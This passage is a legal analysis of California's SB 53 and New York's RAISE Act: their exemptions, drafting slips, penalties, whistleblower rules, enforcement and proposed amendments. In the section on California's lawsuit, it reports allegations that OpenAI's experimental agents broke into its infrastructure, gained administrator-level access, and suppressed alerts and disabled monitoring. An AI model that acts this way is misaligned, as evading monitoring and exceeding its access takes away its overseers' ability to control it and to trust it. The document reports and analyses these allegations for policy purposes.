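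The exemption depends on what the university does with the model. Training a model to study how it reasons would be academic research, but selling access to businesses would not. The location requirement is a little odd, because a university in Massachusetts that let New York students use its frontier model would get no exemption, even if it did the same research as a university in Manhattan.

The act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing to New York institutions, and an associated institute. Their exemption is not limited to research. It does not mention companies that work with them, so a commercial developer that trained a frontier model on Empire AI's computers would still have to comply.

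Another clause preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. For example, a developer could blame a terrorist group that used its model, or a customer who removed the model's safeguards.

The clause would not help much against a claim that the developer broke its framework. If a company skipped a promised test and a criminal later misused the model, the company would still have skipped the test. Pointing to the criminal's guilt could help more when a court decides how severe the violation was, or in a separate lawsuit by victims. Under the clause, nothing in the act prevents the developer from making that argument, but a court does not have to accept it.

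### Drafting slips

The amended act contains several mistakes, most of them in the parts that New York did not copy from California.

The most obvious difference is the phrase "large frontier model", which appears in the clause on failing to file a disclosure statement. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model". A company could argue that the clause doesn't apply because its model is a frontier model but not a "large" one. A court would probably reject this argument and read the phrase to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because only those developers have to file.

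The same clause refers to models operating "in part" in New York, while the prohibition it enforces covers those operating "in whole or in part". Read literally, the clause would exempt a company from the fine if its models operated wholly in New York, which nobody can have intended.

A mistaken cross-reference could matter more. Section 1422 requires the summaries of internal-use assessments, but the clause meant to keep them confidential refers to reports made under section 1421, which requires no such reports. A journalist could request the summaries and argue that the exemption does not cover them. DIGIT would reply that the legislature plainly meant these summaries, since the same section requires a confidential way to submit them. That argument should succeed, but a developer sending details of an unreleased model would prefer not to rely on it.

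The rulemaking section has a misplaced comma. Its list of possible requirements includes "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols", which probably means plans for sharing information after an incident. As printed, "sharing plans and protocols" could be a separate item, which might require a company to share its internal safety plans. Section 1428 begins "except as otherwise provided in this section" but contains no exceptions.

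DIGIT could clarify some of these points by rule, such as the meaning of "large frontier model". It would have a weaker legal basis for correcting the confidentiality clause, because public access to records depends on a different statute, and only the legislature can fix that clause with certainty.

### DIGIT's first months

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect. Spangler identifies him as Marc Gilman, the deputy director, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits the office's work of checking registrations and documents, but the office will also need scientists to judge whether a company's biological tests are any good.

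The Department of Financial Services said the registration portal opened on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027.

Neither Spangler's September article nor EconoTimes' November one mentions any proposed rules. Unless DIGIT acts quickly, developers will have to decide for themselves what "in detail" means when they prepare their first New York frameworks. In an early dispute, a developer could argue in its favour that the state had given no guidance, but that would be a weak defence of a one-sentence answer.

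The state is building some technical expertise elsewhere. Hochul announced on the day the portal opened that a new research center would independently test frontier AI systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research began with a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others. It is based at Binghamton University and can use Empire AI's computing resources, according to SUNY, the state university system. Its researchers will examine questions including whether AI systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*).

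Scientists at such a center could help DIGIT review frameworks by advising whether a company's threshold was meaningful or whether a test was too easy to be informative. But the RAISE Act gives the center no formal role in these reviews and does not require any developer to give it a model. The center can test public models as any customer could. It would need the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model or one without its safeguards.

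## Penalties and enforcement

A large frontier developer that fails to follow its framework, or misleads people about it, risks a civil penalty, which is money a court orders it to pay without a criminal conviction. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, according to EconoTimes, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### What the two states can punish

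In AGORA's copy of SB 53, section 22757.15 lists four punishable acts:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires
- making a statement that the ban on false and misleading statements prohibits
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with the developer's own framework

New York's amended RAISE Act penalises the same four violations. It also fines a large frontier developer $1,000 a day for failing to register with DIGIT, the office that administers the act.

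The word "compliant" extends the first item to incomplete documents, such as a framework that covers only nine of the ten required subjects.

California's list of violations that carry penalties omits some duties, including reviewing the framework every year and keeping redacted text for five years. A developer that never reviewed its framework would therefore face a penalty only if the framework included a commitment to review it. Most frameworks probably will include one, because they must describe how the developer revisits and updates them.

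### How violations add up

If a developer skips an outside test that its framework requires, announces that the test took place knowing it did not, and never sends either state a summary of a risk assessment it has made of its internal model use, it has committed three violations of each law. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, or $3 million in total. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, or $7 million in total. For ten violations, the maximums would be $10 million in California and $28 million in New York.

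Both states could penalise the same conduct, because neither law lets a payment to the other state replace its own penalty. The developer in the example could then owe up to $10 million in total. California bases the amount on the severity of the violation, but SB 53 does not define severity.

The $7 million figure for New York assumes that the higher cap applies even when the state sues over all three violations at once. A company could argue that the higher cap applies only to developers that reoffend after a court has penalised them, which would limit the total penalty in a single lawsuit over three violations to $3 million. The state has the better argument, because a violation happens when a company breaks the law, not when a court rules on it.

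Neither law specifies how to count violations. If a developer releases five models without a promised test, five violations seems the natural count, though the developer might argue that it made only one decision to stop testing. Continuing breaches are harder to count. If a developer promised to monitor its internal models daily and then stopped for 90 days, the Attorney General could claim a violation for each missed day. The developer would answer that it broke one promise once, and that New York's legislature set a daily fine for failing to register but not for breaking a framework.

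The framework's wording could determine whether a lapse counts as one violation or several. "We review the logs every day" describes a separate task for each day, while "we maintain a monitoring system" describes a single continuing one. Fortune (2026) wrote that California's penalties depend on the severity and duration of noncompliance. The statute mentions only severity, but a court could reasonably treat a three-month lapse as more severe than a three-day one.

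### Whether the penalties deter

A $1 million penalty equals about 17 hours of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, and about ten minutes of revenue for one with $50 billion.

A company deciding whether to break a promise would compare the penalty with what it gains. If skipping a two-week test brings in $40 million, a company sure to be fined $1 million still comes out $39 million ahead. With an even chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $500,000, and the cap would have to exceed $80 million for the penalty alone to make the breach unprofitable. Safeguards can be expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI described its stronger security for training and testing as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

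New York's registration fine is weak for the same reason. A developer that stayed unregistered for a year would owe $365,000, which could be less than its share of DIGIT's costs. But DIGIT can also penalise developers for failing to pay that share, so staying off the register might not save any money.

The penalty is only part of what a lawsuit costs a company. The state could demand internal records and question executives under oath, and customers or investors might react badly to a finding that the company had broken its own safety rules. These costs could well exceed $1 million, but a company would face them only if someone detected the breach and the Attorney General chose to sue. Legislators in both states had considered penalties of $10 million or more, which would still have been small for the biggest developers.

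### Smaller frontier developers

Some duties bind every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A developer with $300 million in revenue is too small to count as large. If it loses control of a model, someone dies as a result, and it does not report the incident, it has broken SB 53 but owes no penalty under section 22757.15. New York has the same gap, since the civil actions EconoTimes describes are against large developers.

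Sparing smaller companies fits the California Legislature's wish not to burden them, but that wish is a poor reason to excuse a company that conceals a death. Reporting an incident is a small burden, and a penalty that depends on severity could also have depended on a company's size.

The state may have another way to enforce SB 53 against smaller developers. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and courts have long allowed claims under it based on violations of other statutes. Section 5 of SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a small developer's failure to report was an unlawful practice, and ask a court to order the developer to comply.

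### Who can sue

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, can pass them to other agencies but cannot penalise a developer for filing one late. In New York, the Attorney General brings the lawsuits, and DIGIT can itself impose penalties for some failures to disclose information or pay its assessments.

New York's act expressly bars private lawsuits based on it, but SB 53 has no such provision. SB 53 gives the Attorney General the exclusive right to recover "a civil penalty described in this section" but doesn't mention other remedies. A customer who paid for access to a model because of a promise in the developer's framework might therefore sue under the Unfair Competition Law if the developer broke the promise. The developer would argue that the Legislature wanted the Attorney General to handle all enforcement. The customer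 has the better reading of the text, but would have to show a loss of money or property, which people who are merely exposed to a danger usually can't do.

On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) described the suit as an attempt to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the dangers of the technology, alleging that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. The groups are asking the court to judge whether frontier AI development can be safe at all, which is a much broader question than whether a company breached its framework. A court could decide whether a company skipped a promised test by comparing two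 documents.

### Whistleblowers

Members of the public can report a suspected critical safety incident to Cal OES, but many possible breaches happen inside the company, where only employees see them.

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code protects "covered employees" of any frontier developer, large or not. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not prevent them by contract from disclosing information, or retaliate against them for disclosing it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

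Suppose an engineer who runs hacking tests tells the Attorney General that her company skipped a test its framework requires, and the company fires her three weeks later. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. The company, which holds the personnel records, must then prove that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and, if she wins, can make the company pay her attorney's fees.

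The protection covers an employee's disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, her superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or, more surprisingly, to Cal OES.

Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to each person who makes a report and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that no report goes to an officer or director accused in it.

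Critics think the whistleblower protection covers too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. For example, an accountant who finds an email about a skipped test is not a covered employee, and legislators removed contractors from the bill.

"Illusion" seems too strong a word for the accountant's case. SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report violations of law. A company that ignores its framework now violates SB 53, so the accountant could have a claim under section 1102.5. The accountant does lack SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no rule. Contractors have a stronger complaint, because neither protection is written for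 them.

New York's act has no whistleblower section, so workers there rely on general labor law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has not announced a penalty under SB 53, and the February accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to any announced case. The state's main enforcement effort against a frontier developer began in August 2026 with a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Rob Bonta's office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

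The lawsuit that followed on 16 November alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and the California Department of Justice's opening account of OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing does not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still become relevant later in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes.

Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI ignored its internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state also alleges that swarms of experimental agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

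These allegations resemble two of the acts that SB 53 punishes: misleading statements about risk management and failure to follow a framework. The state may have chosen other laws partly because they would not require it to prove that the models were above the computation threshold, or that the "internal policies" were part of OpenAI's statutory framework. Those laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, but *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct.

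OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

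The private lawsuit against five developers gives some support to the point about OpenAI being singled out, but it is not a defense to the claim about misleading statements. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the promise was misleading even if its competitors had the same trouble controlling their models. The later safeguards are more relevant to what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI misled people before July.

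Boone reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this met SB 53's definition of a deception incident, OpenAI had to report it even if nobody was hurt. The public can't easily check whether it did, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

At a press conference on 7 December, Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53 and investigating xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

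### New York's enforcement unit

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes reported that the unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in her office, and develop policy proposals. There will be no RAISE Act violations to pursue until the act applies in January 2027. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and James said hiring was under way.

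A specialist team could help prove what happened inside a company, which is the hardest part of a framework case. The team could compare any confidential summaries that DIGIT passes on with the developer's framework and transparency reports. It might find, for example, that a company publicly described a risk as "low" three weeks after telling DIGIT that the risk was rising.

### Federal preemption

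Under section 5, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if a defence contract barred a company from revealing a model's intended uses, the company could leave them out of its transparency report but would still have to publish the rest.

After the US Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, supporters of the ban tried that November to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left it out of the final act.

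President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws did not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because executive orders bind federal agencies, not states. To displace either law, the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to legislate.

Supporters of preemption argue that AI models are national products, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. They also argue that different state rules add legal costs without necessarily making anyone safer. The 36 attorneys general replied that AI poses significant risks, especially to children, and that states must be free to use their existing laws and develop new ones. Governor Newsom was still making a related argument in November 2026, when he asked Congress and the president to adopt California's approach or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according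 to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The argument about conflicting rules is fairly weak because the two laws are so similar. It would be stronger if other states passed versions with different definitions, or if California adopted limits on development that New York did not.

### Free speech and trade secrets

The constitutional objection is that a duty to publish a framework forces a company to speak. xAI has already made this argument in a federal lawsuit against another California statute, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Bahrad Sokhansanj's commentary on the case, xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and forces the company to disclose trade secrets in violation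 of the Fifth. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and did not sue. Sokhansanj considers the case important because developers could raise the same arguments against other AI transparency laws.

The case has since gone to appeal. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, joined a brief defending AB 2013 on the grounds that governments have long had substantial authority to require factual, noncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued Colorado's attorney general in April 2026 over that state's AI Act.

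The trade-secret claim would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The speech claim is more serious. A statement such as "an outside laboratory tested this model for three weeks" is plainly factual, but a framework also has to discuss how a model might contribute to mass casualties. A developer that considers such fears exaggerated could argue that the state is forcing it into a political debate. California could answer that the developer only has to describe its own procedures and may add its doubts.

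The duty to follow a framework regulates a company's conduct more than its speech. States have long banned misleading commercial claims, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers blog posts and testimony on public policy, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should help the state defend the ban.

SB 53 is also severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, the rest can survive. For example, a court could strike down the duty to publish a justification for changes to the framework but leave the duty to follow it.

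### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, it asked California to expand the law. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. This would change the law considerably, because SB 53 now lets each developer decide how to monitor its models.

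Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had given a similar warning a year earlier, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also accepted that increasingly advanced models might need these protections.

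The moat objection would be much stronger if the new duties applied to every frontier developer instead of only large ones, because a start-up with $20 million in revenue and no corporate parent would then have to meet them. OpenAI would gain something either way, since it has already paid for much of this monitoring and a law would make its large rivals pay for it too. That is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, but monitoring could still have caught the escaped agents sooner.

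The recommendations that the governor's office released in November go further. They call for baseline standards, independent testing and wider incident reporting. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and allow limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Newsroom America reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

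Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December. Focal News reported that the bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power they use for safety and how much for improving capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power developers devote to recursive self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Cal OES would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

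If the cap were 20%, for example, a company with 100,000 chips could use no more than 20,000 of them for such work at any time. Deciding what counts as such work would be difficult. Using a model to design its successor's training method clearly counts, but using one to fix a bug in the training software is harder to classify, and a company's engineers may use one model for both on the same day.

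Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest", but did not name them. The bill could therefore cover a developer whose revenue is too low for SB 53's framework duty to apply, though a company might not know in advance whether it was fifth or sixth. The cost of independent evaluation was also undecided. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), lawmakers on the same day described a package that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards, and plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency.

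It is unclear from published accounts whether Becker's bill would amend SB 53 or create a separate law. Either way, its independent evaluators would restore some of the outside checking that legislators removed from SB 53 in September 2025, but they would verify the monthly reports and not necessarily whether a developer had followed its framework. The accounts also mention no penalty for exceeding the cap. If the maximum were $1 million per violation, as under SB 53, a company that expected to gain billions from developing the next model first might choose to exceed the cap and pay the penalty.
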